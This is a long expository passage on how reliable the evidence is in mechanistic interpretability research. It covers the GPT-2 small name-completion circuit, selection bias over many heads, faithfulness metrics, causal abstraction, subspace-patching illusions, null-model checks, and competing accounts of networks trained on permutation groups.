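Other checks did not use the templates. The team fed the model a series of random tokens twice in a row, which gave it repeats but no names or grammar. Two of the three supposed duplicate-token heads were among the three heads that attended most strongly to a token's earlier occurrence. The third, head 10 in layer 0, did not stand out. On natural text, it mostly attended to the current token unless that token was a repeated name. The team also calculated what each name mover head would write if it attended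 perfectly to a name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. These results are use-novel evidence for what the individual heads do, because path patching on the templates had not required any of them.

### The best of 144 heads

Wang and colleagues may have found large effects among the 144 heads they searched simply because large searches always turn some up. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues described the same danger in neuroscience in 2009 and called it circular analysis or double dipping. A researcher picks out the part of the brain that responds most strongly in some data and then uses the same data to show how strongly it responds.

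Suppose that no head in GPT-2 small has any effect on the task. A researcher patches each of the 144 heads on the same 50 prompts and averages the change in logit difference. For each head, the change varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 logit, so its average has a standard error of

1/√50 = 0.141 logits

A head chosen in advance would probably have an average close to zero. But the researcher looks for the largest of the 144 averages. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the largest will lie about 2.63 standard errors above zero on average:

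2.63 × 0.141 = 0.37 logits

That is a tenth of the model's logit difference on the task, and anyone who ignored the other 143 heads would call it significant at the 1% level. If the researcher then tests the winning head on 50 new prompts, its expected effect is zero.

Luck in a search of 144 heads does not explain the main effects reported for the name-completion circuit. Wang and colleagues averaged over at least 200 pairs, which would reduce the best head's illusory effect to about 0.19 logits if the spread were the same. Their main effects are much larger. The circuit's logit difference is only 0.24 with the four S-inhibition heads knocked out. It is 0.60 with the three duplicate-token heads knocked out, and restoring just one of them, head 1 in layer 0, brings it back to 1.90.

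The evidence for the backup heads is weaker. The team counted a head as a backup if its effect was above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. If the 2% is a share of the full logit difference, it equals 0.07 logits, which would be one standard error in the example with 200 prompts. To show that each head in the circuit was needed, the team then looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. Even so, two of the backup heads contributed only 0.04 logits each. One or two of the eight backup heads could have been included by chance, though the real spread for these heads may well be smaller than 1 logit. The exact choice of backup heads hardly changes how the circuit behaves, so selection noise is not the main weakness of the claim.

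### When reuse is circular, and what splitting the data fixes

*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (Rubin, 2024) argues that double dipping, like several other practices statisticians warn against, does not usually raise the rate of false positives above the rate the researcher claims. Rubin argues that reusing a dataset is circular only when the same result both suggests a hypothesis and supports it. If patching a head on 50 prompts suggests that the head matters, the size of that effect cannot also confirm that it does. But the researcher could then predict that the head attends to the repeated name in those 50 prompts, and this prediction could fail even though the prompts are old.

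Rubin also holds that the error rate depends on the conclusion. Someone who runs three independent tests at the 5% level, and will reject a single hypothesis if any of them is significant, has a 14.3% chance of rejecting it wrongly. With 144 tests, the chance is 99.9%, so one significant head would be worthless as evidence that at least one head matters. For a conclusion about one particular head, Rubin says, the rate remains 5% however many other heads the researcher tested. Deborah Mayo's account of severe tests counts searching through many results against the claim, and Rubin says he departs from her account.

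Even if Rubin is right about error rates, the best head's apparent effect of 0.37 logits is an overestimate. He is more persuasive when he distinguishes statistical errors, which come from the luck of the sample, from theoretical errors, in which the researcher misinterprets a real effect. An effect that the method itself creates is an example of the second kind, and it will reappear in every new sample.

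Data splitting corrects for luck in the sample. The researcher finds the heads on one set of prompts and measures their effects on another. In the example, this lowers the winning head's expected effect from 0.37 logits to zero. When data are scarce, splitting makes the estimate less precise. With 25 prompts in each half, the standard error rises from 0.14 to 0.20. Templates largely avoid this problem because a computer can generate as many new prompts as needed.

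But both halves come from the same 15 templates, and the researcher measures the same logit difference and disables heads in the same way for both. If one of these choices creates an effect, it will appear in both halves.

*Data Gluttony* (Dale, Rodu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem that arises between studies of large medical registries. One team publishes a finding, and a second team builds a related hypothesis on it and tests that hypothesis on the same patients. If each study has a 5% chance of a false positive and they use separate patients, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. If they share patients and the second is always wrong when the first is, both are wrong 5% of the time. The expected number of errors is the same, but with shared data the errors occur together and look like agreement. The main retests of the name-completion circuit all used sentences that came from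 Wang and colleagues' templates or imitated them. New names can make the sampling errors independent, but a peculiarity of the templates would affect every study.

### Measuring the same circuit in other ways

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the same circuit and templates but varied the test. They chose this circuit because it was the most studied in any language model.

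Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies connections (edges) between heads, but their test disabled whole heads and left all the connections among the remaining 26 open. Miller and colleagues first changed the test to disable every connection outside the circuit, and faithfulness went up. In the version they considered closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

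Several smaller changes also affected the score. It fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence rather than with an average, and when they disabled heads at every position in the text. It rose as they averaged over more three-name sentences, and it was higher for prompts in which the repeated name came first.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Wang and colleagues' method averages the logit differences first, then divides the circuit's average of 2 by the model's 2.25, which gives a faithfulness of 89%. If we instead calculate a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher score when they averaged per-prompt percentages for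 the real circuit.

Scores on single prompts varied enormously, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such variation is largely harmless, because extreme scores often come from how researchers define the measure. If the full model's logit difference on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, though nothing dramatic has happened inside the network. This explains the outliers but is less convincing for the middle half of the scores, which Miller and colleagues found could span as much as 50 percentage points. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

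The choice between logits and probabilities can have similar effects, and Lan and colleagues warn that it can change which components look most important. Suppose the model is choosing between only two names. One head lowers the logit difference from 5 to 4, which takes the correct name's probability from 99.3% to 98.2%. Another lowers it from 0.5 to −0.5, which takes the probability from 62% to 38%. The two heads look equally important when measured by logit difference, but the second looks far more important when measured by probability.

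Miller and colleagues investigated whether one of these methods is the right one, using tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had produced from a known program. One transformer calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the letters. Replacing that connection's activation with the one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same. Setting the activation to zero destroys information that the model needs. The connection is therefore part of the circuit by the second method but not by the first, even though the program is known. Miller and colleagues conclude that defining a circuit requires specifying how to disable the rest of the network, as well as a set of prompts.

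They do think some choices are better than others. For instance, a claim about connections should be tested by disabling connections. Their results give little reason to doubt that the main heads affect the choice of name. But the 87% figure depends on both the circuit and the way it was tested, so it can't show by itself that the circuit accounts for nearly all of the behaviour.

### Tests the circuit could fail

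In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) also used Wang and colleagues' sentences. They worked out the properties an ideal circuit would need and turned them into three statistical tests.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each have the larger logit difference on about half of the prompts, and Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%. The circuit had the larger one on 24%.
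- **Independence.** Once the circuit is disabled, the performance of what remains should have no relation to the full model's. There was still a relation (p = 0.01).
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. As examples of useless connections, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit. Some of the circuit's own connections mattered no more than these, and removing about 20% of them made little difference to its faithfulness.

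The name-completion circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits from compiled transformers passed all three, so the standard can be met. Of the four circuits researchers had found in trained transformers, none passed all three, and the only two that passed any test came from toy models.

A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference on average will trail the full model on most prompts, so the first failure adds little to what Wang and colleagues had reported. The unnecessary connections are more informative. Shi and colleagues also disabled components differently from Wang and colleagues, by replacing activations with those from a sentence with different names. Miller and colleagues had shown that such a change in method can affect the results.

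Shi and colleagues then compared the circuit with random ones, pointing out that a faithfulness score means little otherwise. The name-completion circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. Disabling it also did more harm than disabling a random circuit of the same size. This is good evidence that Wang and colleagues had found components that matter to the task.

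Oddly, when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with ones from sentences with different names, disabling the entire model did less harm than disabling the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set activations to zero instead. They concluded that a circuit cannot be judged only by the effect of disabling it.

### What happens when both names occur twice

The three-step algorithm removes any name that occurs twice, so if both names do, it has nothing left to output. Wang and colleagues saw that this implied a weakness in GPT-2 small. They tested for it by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the words in which John gives her something. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original prompts. To check that adding just any sentence would not have the same effect, they made the sentence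 about John instead, and the figure was 0.4%.

This test comes closest of any in the 2022 paper to a novel prediction, because the claim implied that the model would make a certain mistake, and finding the circuit did not require knowing about that mistake. The authors acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. The result is also better evidence that the model uses repetition than that it uses these 26 heads, since any mechanism that relied on repeated names would have the same weakness.

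The effect is smaller than the algorithm predicts. A model that had removed both names and had to guess between them would be wrong about half the time, but GPT-2 small was wrong less than a quarter of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They generated 200 prompts of each of three types: the original type, one in which Mary's name appears twice, and one in which it appears three times. John's name, the wrong answer, appears twice in every prompt. They ran both the full model and the unchanged 2022 circuit on all the prompts.

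| Times the correct name occurs | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| Twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| Three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The full model did worse as Mary's name was repeated, but it still preferred the right name about 89% of the time when her name appeared twice. The circuit was expected to fail on these prompts, but its accuracy was nearly perfect.

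Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit is tested. In the full model, the second "Mary" triggers repetition detection just as the second "John" does, and one of the S-inhibition heads, head 6 in layer 8, divides its attention between them. But in the original sentences only John occurred twice, so the circuit includes repetition detection only at the second "John". When researchers disable everything outside the circuit, they also erase the signal that Mary has occurred before. John is then the only name the circuit can suppress, so it outputs Mary. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after the label for the second occurrence of the subject.

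This is the sort of theoretical error that Rubin describes. The circuit would score high again with new names, but the researchers' method of isolating the circuit produces the high score. Data splitting could not have revealed the problem, because no sentence from the original templates repeats the correct name.

Most heads in the circuit attended to the same places as before, with weights that changed by less than 0.05. When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the altered prompts, they found all the old heads again. The connections in the new circuits overlapped with those in the original by 92% when the name Mary occurred twice and by 85% when it occurred three times, and the added connections came from the extra words. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair as a description of the list of heads. The three-step algorithm did much worse,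 since it gives no answer on prompts where the model usually gives the right one.

### Would another search find the same circuit?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Most later work uses automatic methods that score every connection in a network and keep those with the highest scores. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat the resulting circuit as an estimate, like an average from an opinion poll, and ask how much it would vary.

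On a single prompt, a connection's importance has an exact value, which is the change in the model's output when a researcher patches that connection. Its importance to the task is the average of these values over every prompt that counts as an example of the task. Nobody can run all of those prompts, so researchers average over a sample and apply a cutoff. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact values for every connection in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The values varied widely from prompt to prompt, and because they were exact, approximation did not cause the variation.

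They used bootstrapping to see what this does to circuits, drawing 100 new sets of prompts at random from one original set, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and running the entire search on each. They did this for three tasks, including name completion, in GPT-2 small and two versions of a newer model, Llama 3.2. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. The circuits differed a great deal in almost every condition, and rewording the prompts or changing the search settings also changed them.

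Bootstrapping is a useful way to retest a circuit on old data. It cannot show that the circuit applies beyond the original prompts, but it does show which parts of the circuit depended on the particular prompts sampled. A connection whose average importance is exactly at the cutoff will appear in about half of the bootstrapped circuits, while one far above the cutoff will appear in nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues' strongest heads have effects well above any plausible noise, so this work casts more doubt on exact lists of connections than on those heads.

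Two papers from 2026 look for remedies. *Certified Circuits* notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and tries to guarantee stability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a search method whose results vary much less between batches of prompts. The method does not remove the variation caused by rewording. The paper attributes that variation to the model, in which prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. If so, a task that can be worded in many ways may have no single circuit.

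That seems to conflict with Nainani and colleagues, who changed the prompts and found every head again. But they changed the prompts by adding one or two sentences to familiar templates, and only the heads matched completely. The connections differed by 8% after one extra sentence and by 15% after two. The 2022 circuit came from 15 templates, nearly all about two people and an object at some place, but a claim about how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects also covers many very different sentences.

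## Matching an algorithm to a network: when almost any claim can pass

The three-step algorithm for name completion did worse in later tests than the list of heads. Causal abstraction is a method for directly testing whether a network implements an algorithm. Under this method, a network implements the algorithm if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations in the network.

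### Swapping one step of a sum

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first works out a + b and then adds c. The test has four steps.

1. Write down the algorithm with its intermediate values. Here there is one, S = a + b, and the output is S + c.
2. Search for a map that picks out the part of the network's activations that holds S.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and copy the part that holds S from the second run into the first.
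4. Check whether the network's output is now what the algorithm would give after the same swap. The proportion of swaps that match, over many pairs of inputs, is the interchange-intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

Let the first input be 2, 3, 4, which adds up to 9, and the second 6, 1, 9, which adds up to 16. In the second run S is 7, so after the swap the algorithm gives 7 + 4 = 11. The network will give other answers if the copied part holds something else:

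| What the copied part holds | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 2 + 10 = 12 |
| a alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

The swap can therefore distinguish (a + b) + c from a + (b + c), which ordinary addition problems cannot do because both expressions always give the same answer.

Finding the map is difficult because a network might keep S in one neuron or spread it over many. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search. In this method, the map converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new values, some of which are set aside for S. The researcher swaps those values between runs and converts the result back into activations. A computer tunes the map, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as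 possible. The researcher then measures swap accuracy on pairs of inputs not used for tuning.

Geiger's team used linear maps, which amount to rotating the activations so that S lies along one or a few directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, so it could itself be a neural network.

### When the map can take any form

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

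- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite strings of text are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

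The theorem also covers only swaps that use values produced by real inputs, which is the kind of swap researchers normally test. Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that the second and third can fail.

The adding network roughly shows why this works. Its activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can look up a + b, b + c, or any other quantity that depends on the input. After the swap, the map can look up activations that make the network output the required number. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to give different inputs different activations and be able to produce every output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

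A proof that a map exists does not show that a computer can find it, so the researchers also searched for maps. In one task, a network received four items and had to judge whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With linear maps, swap accuracy for two proposed algorithms fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network, which would suggest that the intermediate values are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so this apparent difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps also achieved over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

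The team then tested name completion in Pythia, a family of open language models. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate value, which recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% swap accuracy on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models scored lower after training than before.

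One algorithm, which copied the first of the four items before comparing anything, never passed. Its swap accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it. So in practice a flexible search will not confirm every claim, but when it fails, the reason may have more to do with the search than with the network.

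### Why held-out inputs do not solve the problem

Sutter and colleagues measured these accuracies on held-out inputs, and the maps for untrained networks still did well. Held-out inputs guard against a map that has memorised particular sentences, but offer little protection against one that has learned the task. An untrained network scrambles a sentence but keeps nearly all the information in it, so a large map can learn to recover the order of the names and then supply activations that lead to the right answer. It can do the same for new sentences with familiar names.

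Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during tuning. Using new names makes the test much better, because a map that works only for certain names can hardly describe how the network handles names in general.

The usual held-out test fails Mayo's standard of severity, because a false claim would probably pass it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a linear search gives high scores to 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so a high score favours the claim by 9 to 1. If a flexible search gives high scores to 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones, a high score favours the claim by only 1.04 to 1. The map's adjustable settings carry the same penalty as theory B's adjustable parameter in the Mercury example.

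Allowing only linear maps is an obvious remedy, but there is strong evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, so a linear search could miss an algorithm that the network really uses. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was almost perfectly accurate throughout. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear encoding, but admit they cannot formally justify the inference. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

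### A patch through a normally inactive pathway

Even a single direction, the simplest linear map, can mislead researchers. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) studied subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along one or more chosen directions. They showed that such a patch can produce the expected change in output through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

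Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, since it is always 0. Only the third passes x to the output.

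Run the network on 1 and the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Run it on 5 and they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as one would expect. Now patch instead along v, the direction of length 1 that points equally towards the first two units:

v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0)

The value along v is 1/√2 in the first run and 5/√2 in the second. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1. The patch seems to have replaced the input because the variation in the disconnected unit has activated the dormant one.

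Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. On the name task, the S-inhibition heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers read this signal. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP in layer 8, which lies between these two groups of heads, contributed little, but distributed alignment search found a direction inside it that appeared to carry the signal. An MLP in this model computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on anything later. The researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions and patched again. They similarly removed the part of a residual stream direction that the name movers cannot read.

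| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model favoured the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part barely changed the effect of the direction in the residual stream, but it eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the MLP. Patching the entire MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer.

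The team had tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but this did not expose the problem. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction inside it, with an even stronger effect, and what the MLP had learned could not explain that result.

### The reply from Wu, Geiger and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful representation will usually include some of this variation. If so, when removing the disconnected part of a direction weakens the effect, that does not necessarily mean the direction is spurious.

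Their main example was the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that its third unit is the real carrier, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass the test. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched 5 into 1 using only this part, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. By this test, the real carrier would count as an illusion.

The figure of 1.8 depends on the scale chosen. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. If we stretch it to length 1, the patched values are (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the carrier passes. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Without stretching, both fail. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network on either scale, so the example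 is weaker support for both sides. This does not affect the evidence from GPT-2.

Wu and colleagues also questioned that evidence. The patch in the MLP flipped only 4.2% of predictions, compared with swap accuracies of around 85% in their earlier study of another model. They regarded this as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large fall in logit difference need not change the answer. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by half but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size together would flip the prediction.

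In the 2023 paper's second case, patches in a larger GPT-2 changed the location the model gave for the Eiffel Tower. The team had tuned each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction may only mean "return the other answer" and would probably fail on any other fact. This objection is convincing, but it does not apply to the name task, where the researchers used separate test data.

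When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on the name task, they got almost the same results, with swap accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. They also found that the attention heads in layer 8 were largely responsible for adding the signal. Leaving out heads 6 and 10, two of the S-inhibition heads from 2022, lowered accuracy the most, but the two together reached less than 20% accuracy. This different method supported part of the older claim but suggested that the signal is spread over more heads.

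Neither team thinks this MLP normally supplies the model with information about which name came first. They disagree over how to describe a patch that works anyway. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, and that the patch might separate them. They think this unlikely, because their argument implies that such a pair should exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components. They also concede that rotating the three-unit network's hidden values would make the "illusory" direction look like the real one. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that components such as MLPs and attention heads are the right units of explanation.

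Geiger, who had co-written the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) kept the word "illusion" but added that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every signal at that position must pass through, and checking more than the final output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want patching studies to state their assumptions, including that there are no dormant pathways.

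### Many explanations for one small network

One might hope that more thorough testing would always leave a single explanation standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this with networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. An example is "exactly one of A and B is true", which a network could compute in at least two ways:

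- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues found several explanations at every stage of their analysis. Different circuits reproduced the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network under causal tests, and each could match more than one of its subspaces. Statisticians call a problem non-identifiable when the available observations do not determine a unique answer.

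Collecting more inputs would not help here, because a Boolean function of two variables has only four possible inputs and a researcher can try them all. To choose between two explanations that have passed every test so far, the researcher needs a test on which their predictions differ or an independent reason to exclude one, such as a limit on how complicated an explanation may be.

### The dead salmon and the untrained network

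In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the photographs, because it had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT. The researchers gave the model random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for activity related to whether each review was positive. Without a correction for multiple tests, some components of the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% level. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences.

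The correlations are easy to deal with, because a standard correction would probably remove them. The probe is harder, because it may well have found something real. Even with random weights, BERT turns different words into different numbers, and "wonderful" and "awful" occur at different rates in good and bad reviews. It would still be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

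Researchers can address this mistake with a null model, a comparison system that should lack the claimed structure, often the same network with random weights. They apply the same method to both. Suppose a probe is right 85% of the time on a trained network and 70% on an untrained one, where guessing would give 50%. Training accounts for 15 of the 35 percentage points above chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a formal test of this kind removed some false discoveries from probing and greatly reduced the size of other effects. Lan and colleagues suggest that auditors of interpretability research run the method on random models or scrambled labels and confirm that the results get worse.

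The choice of null model can change the conclusion. A GPT-2 with random weights would have no systematic preference for Mary over John, so a patch would have had nothing to reverse. Comparing against such a model could have made the direction in the MLP look like a real discovery. Makelov's team learned more by randomising only the MLP. Other options include resetting a single block of layers or using a copy of the network from partway through training.

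Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into candidate features, have also failed a check of this kind. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites 2025 work by Heap and colleagues, in which these tools found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights. An untrained transformer preserves many of the patterns in the text it processes, so a feature that responds to recognisable text is weak evidence that the model learned the corresponding concept.

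Features found in trained models may still be meaningful despite this result. A feature that responds to song titles in an untrained network might reflect only the words in the titles, while a similar feature in a trained network could also affect what the model writes next. To find out, a researcher would have to change the feature in each network and compare the effects.

Beating a null model also doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A network trained to add three numbers, a, b and c, will outperform an untrained one whether it first computes a + b or b + c. It could help to run the network on 2, 3, 4 and replace part of its activations with those from a run on 6, 1, 9. The answer should be 11 if that part holds a + b and 12 if it holds b + c. But the map that picks out the part must be too simple to do the addition itself.

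## Networks that multiply permutations: two theories fitted to the same experiments

In 2023 and 2024, two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine two reorderings of five objects into the single reordering that has the same effect. Each team published a detailed account of how the network worked, and each account had passed that team's own tests, but the two accounts disagreed. Lan and colleagues open their argument for auditing interpretability research with this dispute.

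### Six ways to reorder three objects

The reorderings of a list form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member must do nothing, every member must have an inverse that undoes it, and (ab)c must equal a(bc). The 120 reorderings of five objects form the group called S₅. Three objects have only six reorderings, few enough to work through by hand.

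The product ab means "do b, then a". Suppose b swaps the first two objects, and a moves every object one place to the right, with the last going to the front. Then b turns ABC into BAC, and a turns BAC into CBA, so ab swaps the first object with the third. Doing a before b turns ABC into ACB instead, so the order matters.

A subgroup is a smaller group within a group. For example, the two reorderings that leave the first object in place, doing nothing and swapping the last two, form a subgroup. Following each of these with a swap of the first and third places gives the two reorderings that send the first object to third place. A set made from a subgroup in this way is called a coset. The six reorderings divide into three cosets of this subgroup, according to whether the first object ends up first, second or third.

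A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. If the three places are the corners of an equilateral triangle, each reordering is a rotation or reflection of the triangle and can be described by a 2 × 2 matrix. This representation is irreducible, meaning that it does not break down into smaller ones. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same group as an illustration and lists two other irreducible representations, which use single numbers instead of matrices. One assigns 1 to every reordering. The other, the sign representation, assigns 1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

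### The theory that the network multiplies matrices

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one layer of 128 neurons on S₅. Each neuron has two tables, one for each input, and each table holds a number for each of the 120 reorderings. The neuron adds the two numbers for its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. Output weights then turn the neurons' values into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. They trained the network on 40% of the 14,400 input pairs, and it learned to answer the rest correctly.

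They proposed that the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr[ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹)]

Here c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The product of the three matrices is ρ(abc⁻¹). If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ leaves every item in place, and its matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

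With three objects, the do-nothing matrix has a trace of 2. A rotation through an angle θ has a trace of 2 cos θ, which is −1 for a third of a turn in either direction, and every reflection has a trace of 0. So only c = ab scores 2. In the example above, the right answer is to swap the first and third objects. The other two swaps score −1, because undoing one swap and then doing a different one gives a rotation. The remaining three candidates score 0.

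A network can also add scores from several representations. In this example, if it includes the sign representation, the right answer scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the best wrong answers score −1 + 1 = 0, so the gap grows from 2 to 3. The main S₅ network used the sign representation and a representation by 4 × 4 matrices, which Chughtai and colleagues call the standard representation.

### The theory that the network checks cosets

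In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) recreated this set-up for S₅ and S₆, the 720 reorderings of six objects. They looked at the number each neuron received from each input before applying ReLU. For a typical neuron, this number was nearly the same for every reordering in a coset and different for other cosets.

They concluded that each neuron helps to answer a question about ab, such as whether it sends the first object to third place. In the three-object case, the answer depends on two facts: the place to which b sends the first object, and the place from which a fills the third. If these are the same place, ab sends the first object to third. A neuron could check this with the following numbers:

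| Place | Number from b, if b sends the first object here | Number from a, if a fills the third place from here |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −2 |

The two numbers cancel only when the places match. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and the network can rule out every answer in the coset. A negative sum also means a mismatch, but ReLU turns it into zero, so the network needs another neuron with all the signs reversed. There are nine such checks for three objects and 25 for five, and their results together identify a single reordering.

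Stander and colleagues had found the pattern by examining a few neurons, so they checked it in 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆. For each neuron, they tried every subgroup (S₅ has 156 and S₆ has 1,455) and divided the variation within cosets by the total variation. The lowest ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below one millionth for the vast majority of those. Trying so many subgroups will produce some close fits by chance, but not that close. Removing the neurons that fit no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

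### Evidence that fits both theories

Chughtai and colleagues offered four main pieces of evidence for matrix multiplication. Stander and colleagues argued that most of this evidence fits the coset theory equally well, and reported that they could not reproduce the rest.

The network's scores were one piece. In the main S₅ network, their correlation with the traces was 0.77 for the standard representation and 0.51 for the sign. Together the two sets of traces accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. But a network could get similar scores by counting how many cosets ab and c have in common. For three objects, this means counting the objects that ab and c put in the same place:

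| Candidate c | Turns ABC into | Trace | Objects in the same place as in CBA |
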